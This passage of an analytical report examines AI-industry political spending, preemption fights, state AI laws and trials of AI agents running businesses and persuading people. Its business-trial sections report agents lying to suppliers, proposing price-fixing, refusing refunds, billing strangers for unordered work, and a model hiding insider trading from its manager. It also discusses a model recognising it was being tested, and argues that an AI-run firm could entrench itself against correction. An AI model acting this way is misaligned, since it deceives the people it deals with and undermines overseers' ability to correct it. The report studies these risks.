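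Rival businesses can lobby for correction, as the expected winners from the Waxman-Markey bill did, and correction itself can create new supporters. In 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the limits on lead in gasoline, and everyone expected the review to weaken them. Loeb recounts in *Leading the Charge* that many refiners, which had opposed such limits since the 1920s, now opposed loosening them. The government tightened the rules in October 1982. A likely reason for the refiners' change is that large refiners had already paid for equipment to make fuel with less lead, and looser limits would have helped competitors that had not. Coate and Morris's argument about investments therefore also applies to corrective rules, which gain defenders once companies have invested in complying.

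Public attention makes delay riskier for politicians, especially those who face competitive elections. The ozone hole was unusually easy to understand because scientists could show it in pictures made from satellite data. A slow rise in heart disease is harder to see, and few people can tell whether sugar caused their own illness.

An authoritative official finding can give politicians and doctors a reason to act or to wait. In 1926, an independent and respected committee found no good grounds to ban leaded gasoline, and the industry benefited from its report for decades. Such findings speed up correction only if the scientists have enough data to detect the harm.

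None of these conditions stops executives from profiting during the delay. Quick told Brownell that individual executives should face criminal and civil liability, even years later. That would make delay less valuable to managers who expect to leave before the company has to pay.

The comparison cannot show how much each condition matters. Four conditions that may each be present or absent make sixteen combinations, and there are only six cases. The cases also influence one another. Companies sell harder in their remaining markets after a ban, as Innospec did with lead, and campaigners copy successful laws from neighbouring countries, as Mexican campaigners did.

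The selection of cases is an even bigger problem. Quick called a large and lasting fall in consumption the most important criterion for choosing products, so the research leaves out every product whose makers have kept consumption high. The loop would be strongest in those cases. A fairer study would follow every product that scientists had credibly linked to serious harm by a set date, such as 1980, including those that still sell well.

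## What AI companies' political spending has bought so far

Most of the AI industry's election spending dates from August 2025 or later, so it is too early to measure a correction lag. But we know the results of the 2026 elections and what has happened to the main AI laws. Unlike the tobacco industry, AI companies and investors are paying for two campaigns that oppose each other over how strict the rules should be.

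### The two camps

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that wants light national rules to replace state laws. Public First, which launched a few months later to counter it, wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | August 2025 | Later in 2025 |
| Known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman (at least $25 million), the AI company Perplexity and other technology investors | Anthropic (at least $20 million, not for use in elections), its chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million), employees of other AI companies |
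| Money it says it has raised | More than $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |

Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and Greg Brockman is the president of OpenAI. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) reports the two investors' gifts. The totals come from the networks themselves, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Election filings show less. AI-focused committees had raised $107 million for federal races by mid-August, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). Both networks include nonprofit groups that don't have to name their donors and probably hold much of the difference. Meta's super PACs for state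 elections are separate.

Spending on ordinary lobbying is much smaller. Disclosure filings show that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from about $1.8 million and $0.7 million respectively in 2024. The main American drug industry group spent $38 million in 2025.

The two camps agree on more than their advertisements suggest, and both support some safeguards, especially for children. Brad Carson, who heads Public First's main nonprofit, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed comprehensive rules. Josh Vlasto, a leader of Leading the Future, denied that his group opposed state laws.

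OpenAI says it has given Leading the Future nothing and that Brockman donated personally. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, notes that Brockman has described these donations as serving OpenAI's mission. It also quotes a Washington policy strategist who says congressional offices treat the network's wishes as OpenAI's. Anthropic barred Public First from spending its gift on elections, but a gift for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns.

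Both camps also have something to gain. Light rules would save money for the companies that Leading the Future's donors have invested in. Strict rules might benefit Anthropic, which advertises its attention to safety, if they cost its rivals more, although Anthropic would have to obey them too.

### Spending out of expected profit

The loop starts with profit from a product already on sale, but much of the AI industry's political money comes from people who expect to profit later. Leading the Future's main super PAC raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from venture capital. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year when Brockman first donated.

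Suppose an investor owns AI shares worth $20 billion, and strict rules would cut their value by 5%, or $1 billion. A $25 million donation would then make financial sense if it lowered the chance of those rules by more than 2.5 percentage points. This holds even if the AI company has not earned anything yet.

Political spending can begin before the correction lag, which starts when there is credible evidence of harm. Most of the state laws in dispute require AI companies to publish safety plans, report serious incidents or hire auditors. These laws would produce evidence that could justify a correction, though they are not corrections themselves because they do not sharply reduce harm. Blocking them could postpone the start of the lag, just as DuPont postponed it by keeping its studies of fluorinated chemicals secret.

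Wealth that depends on expectations can also disappear quickly. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November elections, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) links the fall to the new Congress. Investors may have had other reasons to sell. But if only 1% of the loss reflected the prospect of regulation, that share would be $25 billion, more than 300 times what AI super PACs spent on the elections. Delaying regulation could therefore be worth a great deal, but the money to pay for it is less dependable than income from cigarettes.

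### The 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. More than a quarter of that went to one race, the June Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the total from all pro-safety groups at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had been the favourite and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him, so the result doesn't show that Leading the Future's money defeated Bores. After winning, Lasher promised to pursue the same AI rules and told both companies that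 he would not take his cues from them, so the seat will probably still go to a supporter of regulation.

Elsewhere, most candidates the networks backed won their primaries, but many were incumbents, who usually win anyway. By early July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won and one had lost. Every candidate Public First supported had won except Bores.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how misleading super PACs' success rates can be. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, claimed a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

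After the Bores race, the AI networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks still had money: Leading the Future had $31 million in reserve in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and just over $20 million after the election.

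In its most expensive competitive general-election race, two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either AI camp supported in the closest races also lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* counts nine defeats in the first twelve competitive races called, but that count also covers spending by the cryptocurrency industry, which spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so many of these Republicans would probably have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

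Voters were clearer about data centers, the large buildings that house AI computers, and rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. Unlike the scattered harm in Olson's theory, the noise, construction and fears of higher electricity bills that a data center brings are concentrated in one area, so its opponents can find one another and organise. Ballot measures also let voters decide directly, which makes friendly legislators less useful to the industry.

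AI in general mattered less to voters. In one survey that Rogelberg cites, it ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen faster than that of any other. The industry's spending may have contributed to that rise. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the spending made AI a more visible issue.

In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

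### Why a lost race is weak evidence

Altman may be right, but election results alone can't settle the question. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly sending a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future is signaling that politicians who regulate AI without consulting the industry will become targets, while Public First is signaling that they will have wealthy supporters.

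If the attack on Bores persuaded twenty of the about 7,400 state legislators in the United States to each drop an AI bill, Leading the Future paid $400,000 per abandoned bill, and it would have got the same result if Bores had won. Nobody keeps a record of bills that legislators decided not to write, a gap in the evidence that also weakens Kang's study of energy lobbying.

Donating to a candidate in a safe seat may help the donor get a meeting, as Kalla and Broockman's experiment found, even though it does not change who sits in Congress. The member may also later chair the committee that handles AI.

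The cryptocurrency industry is the usual example of this strategy working. Fairshake and its allies spent heavily in 2024, and in 2025 Congress passed a stablecoin law that the industry wanted. But Donald Trump also campaigned in support of cryptocurrency, so the law might have passed with much less spending. White argues that super PACs depend on politicians' fear of them, and that the 2026 defeats have reduced it. A super PAC can influence politicians without spending money while they all believe its threat, but it has to spend heavily once a few of its targets have survived.

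### Federal preemption

Preemption is the policy that most clearly divides the two camps. Congress has not passed it, despite several attempts.

| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | Republicans look for another bill that could carry preemption | Failed |
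| December 2025 | An executive order sets up a task force to sue states and threatens some of their broadband funds | In force, but it cannot repeal state laws |
| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law |
| June 2026 | A bipartisan House draft would preempt some state laws for three years | Its sponsors are rewriting their bill |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws | Still a proposal |

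Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to pass the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, the Financial Times reported in June 2025. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties also objected, because they wanted to keep their states' powers. Their objections probably mattered more than Anthropic's, since one company's views are unlikely to explain a near-unanimous Senate vote against the ban. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another attempt in November.

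Supporters of preemption have done better with the president. Brockman gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC in 2025, and Trump signed the executive order that December. But Trump had called for a single federal standard in July, and many of his advisers came from the technology industry. As with the menthol ban, the timing is consistent with the donation having bought the decision, but also with the donor having given to someone who already agreed.

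The order's legal force is limited. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission can erase state laws. The threat of a lawsuit can still make a state reconsider its laws.

The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the ten-year ban. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. When a version of the plan appeared in June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

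In November one of the bill's sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, called for "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. So after more than a year of heavy spending, the bill has moved away from what Leading the Future wanted.

### State laws

The industry has had more success weakening state laws than stopping them. California's first major AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and exposed them to lawsuits if they failed to. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, while Anthropic cautiously supported an amended version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying it was too broad and could stifle innovation.

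A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The industry's opposition to SB 1047 may therefore have delayed California's law by a year and weakened it. But several Democratic members of Congress had also opposed SB 1047, and Newsom appointed a panel of academics whose report influenced the second law.

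New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. After the legislature passed it in June 2025, technology investors and trade groups lobbied for changes. Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Leading the Future then supported the final law while continuing to oppose Bores. Lobbying may not have been Hochul's only reason, because her changes also brought the law closer to California's, which makes it easier for companies to comply with both.

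This was a bigger win for the industry than Bores's defeat, and it came six months before the primary. It also meant changing one governor's mind rather than winning over tens of thousands of voters. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a critical incident, much less time than California allows.

Illinois went further in July 2026, weeks after the Bores primary. Its law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Leading the Future's campaign in New York may have been meant to deter other states, but it did not deter the governor of Illinois. The earlier laws may have helped, because companies that already publish safety frameworks for California have less reason to oppose the same requirement in a second state.

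Colorado, by contrast, retreated from its 2024 AI Act, which regulated the use of AI in important decisions such as hiring. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said it removed many safety and testing requirements. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over the original law, but no court had ruled. The lawsuits may have pressured the state to replace the law, but Polis had already expressed doubts about the original when he signed it.

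### The European Union's postponement

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment delayed the first date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

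In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, estimated that year that the digital industry was spending €151 million annually on lobbying EU institutions. The American government was also pressing the EU to relax its technology rules.

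But officials also had practical reasons for the delay. The organisations writing the technical standards for high-risk systems had fallen behind, and some governments had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. If the missing standards alone would have forced a year's delay, lobbying accounts for only four of the sixteen months, but it may account for all sixteen if officials could have enforced the law without the standards.

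Many of the companies that asked for a pause use AI in their products but do not develop the most advanced models, so the amendment was not simply a victory for AI developers. It also made the law stricter in one respect, by banning apps that create fake nude images of real people.

### Public comments and an AI-written news site

American agencies usually invite public comments before making a rule. An industry could use this step to overwhelm officials with technical material that only its own experts understand. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information.

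The researchers used a language model to extract the citations in each comment, then compared comments of similar length. Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as individual businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Businesses relied mostly on websites, but trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did.

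Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators. Their result also fits poorly with companies' calls for "evidence-based" policy. But they counted citations and did not test whether a comment changed a rule. A company with easy access to officials may not need to write a well-sourced comment. Earlier research on other industries found that businesses influenced final rules more than other commenters did.

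Some of the industry's other methods resemble the tobacco companies' use of front groups. In 2026 Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, paid for a campaign in which marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video on the dangers of Chinese AI.

An apparently independent news site, The Wire by Acutus, published articles attacking the AI industry's critics. For *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Tyler Johnston of an industry watchdog ran the site's 94 articles through an AI-text detector, which marked 69% as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. A "reporter" who emailed an AI safety advocate for an interview appears to have been an AI agent. The site's public data showed that the final review of a typical article took 44 seconds, and that the site published 42 articles its own software had marked as needing revision.

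Johnston inferred that the site was connected to Leading the Future from shared consultants and similar arguments. Landymore called the site's links to OpenAI circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had since ended the vendor's contract. The reply confirms some connection, but not that Leading the Future ordered or paid for the articles.

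The site probably influenced few people. Johnston found only four Twitter posts that linked to it. A few people with AI software could run the site, whereas R.J. Reynolds needed a public relations firm, a coalition and rallies in twelve states to make its campaign look independent.

### The industry's case against bad rules

Leading the Future says it wants a single set of national regulations. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the industry argues that fifty sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage. This argument is plausible for a small company that would need lawyers in every state, but it is weaker against New York's RAISE Act, which applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

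A better argument is that AI changes too quickly for conventional rules. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) notes that some laws apply to any model above a technical threshold, which may cover only the most advanced models when a law passes but many ordinary ones a few years later. Such thresholds can also miss new methods, as some did when developers began to improve models through extra training after the main training run. On this view, blocking a badly designed rule does not necessarily delay correction, because the rule might do little to reduce harm.

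Ball proposes that governments license several private organisations to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met the standard would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. But expected damages are one of the few things that make it costly for a company to delay correcting harm. If the certifiers were lax, developers would lose that incentive and the public would gain little in return. Ball includes government oversight to prevent this, so the proposal depends on whether the overseers can resist the industry's pressure.

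The industry's behaviour only partly supports its argument. Leading the Future backed the RAISE Act once it resembled California's law. But the ten-year ban would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws and put no national safety rule in their place. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who helps lead his party's work on AI, told CNBC that both parties disapprove of "preempting with nothing".

The FRONTIER Act is a fairer test because audits are one of the three areas it covers. A company that objects only to conflicting rules should be willing to accept a national audit requirement as strict as Illinois's.

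## Tests of AI systems that run businesses and persuade people

AI-run firms exist in late 2026, but those with published accounts are small, and most are experiments. The best documented belong to Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents (models that can send emails, pay bills and take other actions by themselves). It has put agents in charge of vending machines, a shop, a café and fifteen online businesses.

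### Shops and a café

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which Andon Labs and Anthropic had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic later recounted that the model lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. A second phase that year added an AI "CEO" to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80% and the store began to make money, according to The Decoder. But another vending machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated its AI manager into giving away all the stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

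In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent based on Google's Gemini a budget of $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm, where humans prepared and served everything. The agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that after about a month the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of the budget, some of it on setup.

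The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened the same month. Its AI manager, Luna, had $100,000 and signed a lease, haggled with suppliers and hired staff, according to *World's first AI store manager*. In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had needed a reminder of its own written policy. A visitor in September found no customers and a business losing money fast, though *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer) noted that the employees were satisfied.

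Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. If so, it could stay open for years without making a profit, and its survival would be weak evidence of Luna's skill.

### Online businesses with real money

In the newest trial, which began on 30 November 2026, three of the strongest available models each started five online businesses, with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card for each. After 77 hours all fifteen businesses had lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the revenue.

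| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least, but an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Claude found products people wanted, including funeral programmes printed the same day and energy reports for building permits, but spent too much on advertising. Together the businesses spent more than $4 for each dollar of revenue, not counting the cost of running the models.

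Three days is a short time to judge a new business. Many human founders would also have lost money, though the trial had no human group for comparison. The rules banned human help, but Astra requested it 21 times, partly because it would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf.

An earlier trial with fewer rules went worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how seven models were each given $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they attracted eleven genuine visitors and earned nothing, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. They spent about $360 of the money they were given, and the computing cost about $2,800. Most of the agents chose to do nothing most of the time, and one stayed idle for more than 40 hours in a row.

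The company had previously given GPT-5.6 Sol an existing phone app to run for 24 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports five new users, no new revenue and a loss of $447.

### Simulated companies

Models do much better in simulations. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices, and deal with late deliveries and refund demands. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. As of September 2026, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of $15,515.

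Running a model through the year is also cheap. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost at $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, which earned nearly as much as Astra. Many managers earn more than $104 in a day. Progress has been fast. Grok 4.3 ended its year with $35, and the later Grok 4.7 ended with $10,537.

Models did worse in a harder simulation. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has a model run a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It tested sixteen models three times each, and only three finished any run with more money than they started with. Claude Fable 5 did best, with $12.6 million, but went bankrupt in one of its three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt in the other two.

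A simple program with fixed prices and a few rules made $15.8 million, more than any model. The comparison slightly favors the program, because the researchers tried many versions of the rules and reported the best one. Stronger models released since then might do better.

The scores are also a poor measure of whether a company would last. In its successful run, GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers quickly and lost them all by day 420, but still finished with a lot of money. A real firm in that position could spend money on politics but would have no business left to protect.

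Simulations have other weaknesses. In Vending-Bench, a language model plays the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues point out that it may reward promises a real supplier would ignore. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) adds that these simulated replies make results vary from run to run. Most of the newer simulations listed in *AutoVend* (2026) cover a single shop or machine, so they don't test whether an AI system can manage a growing business.

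A model may also realise that it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November, and 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recalled details from the paper that describes the simulation. It suspected that complaining customers and failing suppliers were part of the test, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. The same model made 11 of the 12 sales in the trial with real money, so its low score probably understates its ability.

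Running a company also involves much ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee.

### Breaking rules for profit

AI agents given a profit goal sometimes break rules without being told to. In the September tests on Vending-Bench, all three new models lied to suppliers about prices, and some refused refunds to customers. In every game where several models ran vending machines at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or agreed to price-fixing, which is a crime in most rich countries.

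Misconduct was not necessary for success. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied. Misconduct can also change between versions of a model. Claude Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times and always rejected it, though it still lied to suppliers.

Some of the victims in the Bottleneck Labs trial were real people. The agents sent 2,797 emails, many unsolicited, and two agents billed strangers a total of $12,431 for work nobody had ordered. After people complained, the company stopped those two agents and cancelled the invoices. The complaints worked quickly because a human owner was watching and did not want to keep the money, but the owner of a profitable AI-run firm might be slower to act.

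None of these trials tested whether an agent would mislead a regulator. The nearest well-known experiment is from 2023, when the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had GPT-4 manage a simulated investment portfolio under pressure to perform. It usually traded on an illegal inside tip and then hid the reason from its manager. This is evidence that a model can conceal wrongdoing from an overseer, but GPT-4 is an old model and the overseer was not a public official.

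### Changing minds on political questions

The evidence on persuasion is better, because researchers can randomly assign people to talk to an AI system or not. In the largest trial, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and many then discussed it with a model instructed to change their minds.

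The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among those who had disagreed at first. A conversation was 40–50% more persuasive than a short written message. About two fifths of the effect, or slightly less, remained a month later.

Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference. The most effective approach was to give people many factual claims, but in the most persuasive set-up nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Extra training also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then one of the best-known commercial models, so a company would not need the most advanced AI to copy the method.

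Opinions about candidates seem harder to change, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two main candidates before the 2024 presidential election. The model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model supporting Trump had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

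A company defending a harmful product may need people to believe something false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could change the beliefs of about 2,700 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. GPT-4o was about as good at strengthening their belief as at weakening it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories. That safeguard would help only if the company running the model chose to use it or was required to.

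These effects would probably be much smaller in a campaign. The participants had agreed to take part, usually for pay, and read what the model wrote. Most voters would ignore an invitation to discuss a chemical rule with a chatbot. If 2% accepted and each moved by 10 points, average opinion would move by 0.2 points, and less than 0.1 points of that shift would remain a month later. Voters also hear from the other side, which can use the same models.

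Evidence from ordinary campaigns supports this caution. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact in American general elections had about zero average effect on which candidate people voted for. A 2025 study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of reaching voters and estimated that AI conversations would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. That is a useful saving, but reaching voters remains expensive even if AI makes arguments cheap to produce. The study also found that traditional methods were much easier to expand.

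AI persuasion might matter more for an obscure regulation than for a presidential election, because people have weaker opinions about the regulation. But few of them would contact an official afterwards, and none of these trials measured whether participants did.

### Letters, public comments and legal work

An AI system can also write to officials directly. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of them, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. The reply rate for the AI-written emails was lower by less than two percentage points. Current models write far better, so the gap may have disappeared. But a reply doesn't show that an email changed a legislator's vote, and legislators may have become more suspicious since they learned that such emails are common.

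Public comments are similarly easy to produce. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 computer-written comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the federal government received. People who tried to tell them apart from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government about them, and it removed them.

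A real campaign later used AI in much the same way. In June 2025 the air-quality board for the Los Angeles region narrowly rejected rules to phase out gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. The Los Angeles Times later reported that many of the comments came through a platform that uses AI to write messages. The board might have voted the same way without those comments, because the rules would have raised costs for some households.

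Public comments on a proposed rule can delay it even if they persuade nobody. American agencies must respond to significant points in the comments before they issue a rule, and a court may strike the rule down if they don't. The tobacco industry needed a national effort to generate its comments on the indoor air proposal in the 1990s. A model could write as many different letters in days, although officials can also use AI to sort them.

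AI also makes legal work cheaper. In a randomised trial, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) gave 127 law students six tasks, such as drafting a memo or analysing a complaint. Students with AI tools worked much faster on most tasks, and their work was generally better. One of the tools also led to more invented facts and sources, and judges have penalised lawyers for citing cases that don't exist. The trial didn't test whether the work would have won a lawsuit.

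These tests show that AI can do some of the work of influence cheaply and well. They did not measure political power, because no trial gave an agent a company's contacts, donations or jobs to offer, or tested whether its work changed a law or rule.

Cheaper work may also help the side with less money. Halving the price of a letter or legal brief would hardly matter to a company like Meta, but it might let a small environmental group bring a lawsuit it otherwise couldn't afford.

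## Could an AI-run firm entrench itself before correction begins?

No AI-run firm has yet defended a harmful product against a government. The case that one could put itself beyond correction is therefore an argument, and it has four premises:

1. An AI-run firm could grow much faster than correction moves.
2. It could turn money into influence more cheaply than other firms can.
3. It would try to.
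4. Its influence would become entrenchment.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 41% chance. At 50% each, it would have a 6% chance.

### Growth against the correction lag

Over a five-year correction lag, revenue that grows by 5% a year reaches 1.28 times its starting level, while revenue that triples every year reaches 243 times its starting level.

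| Yearly growth | Size after a two-year lag | Size after a five-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.10 times | 1.28 times |
| 50% | 2.25 times | 7.6 times |
| 200% (tripling) | 9 times | 243 times |

Shortening the lag from five years to two hardly matters for the slow-growing firm, but it means regulators face the tripling firm when it is 1/27 the size. These multiples can mislead, because influence depends on a firm's actual size. A firm that starts with $1 million in annual revenue and triples it every year for five years ends with $243 million, which Meta takes in about every eleven hours.

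Nobody has published accounts for a large AI-run firm. The best available figures come from human-managed companies that sell AI, so they show how fast demand for AI can grow, not how well AI can manage a business. Anthropic's revenue was $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1,382 million of a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

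That growth is already slowing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Sustained for a year, the first rate would multiply revenue by about 36 and the second by less than five. Even tripling every year can't last long at this size. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $68 billion a year, and five years of tripling would raise that to $16.5 trillion, about half the current yearly output of the United States.

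Several things could slow growth long before then. Computing capacity is scarce, and Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term contracts that cost much more than its long-term ones. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. Customers may also run out of new uses, and *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that demand for the company's products is nearing saturation.

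OpenAI's growth seems to have stopped, though two flat months may turn out to be a pause. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its own expectations. It had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Annualised revenue is a rough measure that projects a short period over a whole year, and OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

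Growth could speed up again if AI systems do more of the research that improves them. On 2 November Anthropic told investors it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Eight days later the company said it had met that definition, mainly because of what it expected from future models. Faster research would help its rivals too, so better models would not necessarily make any one company grow faster.

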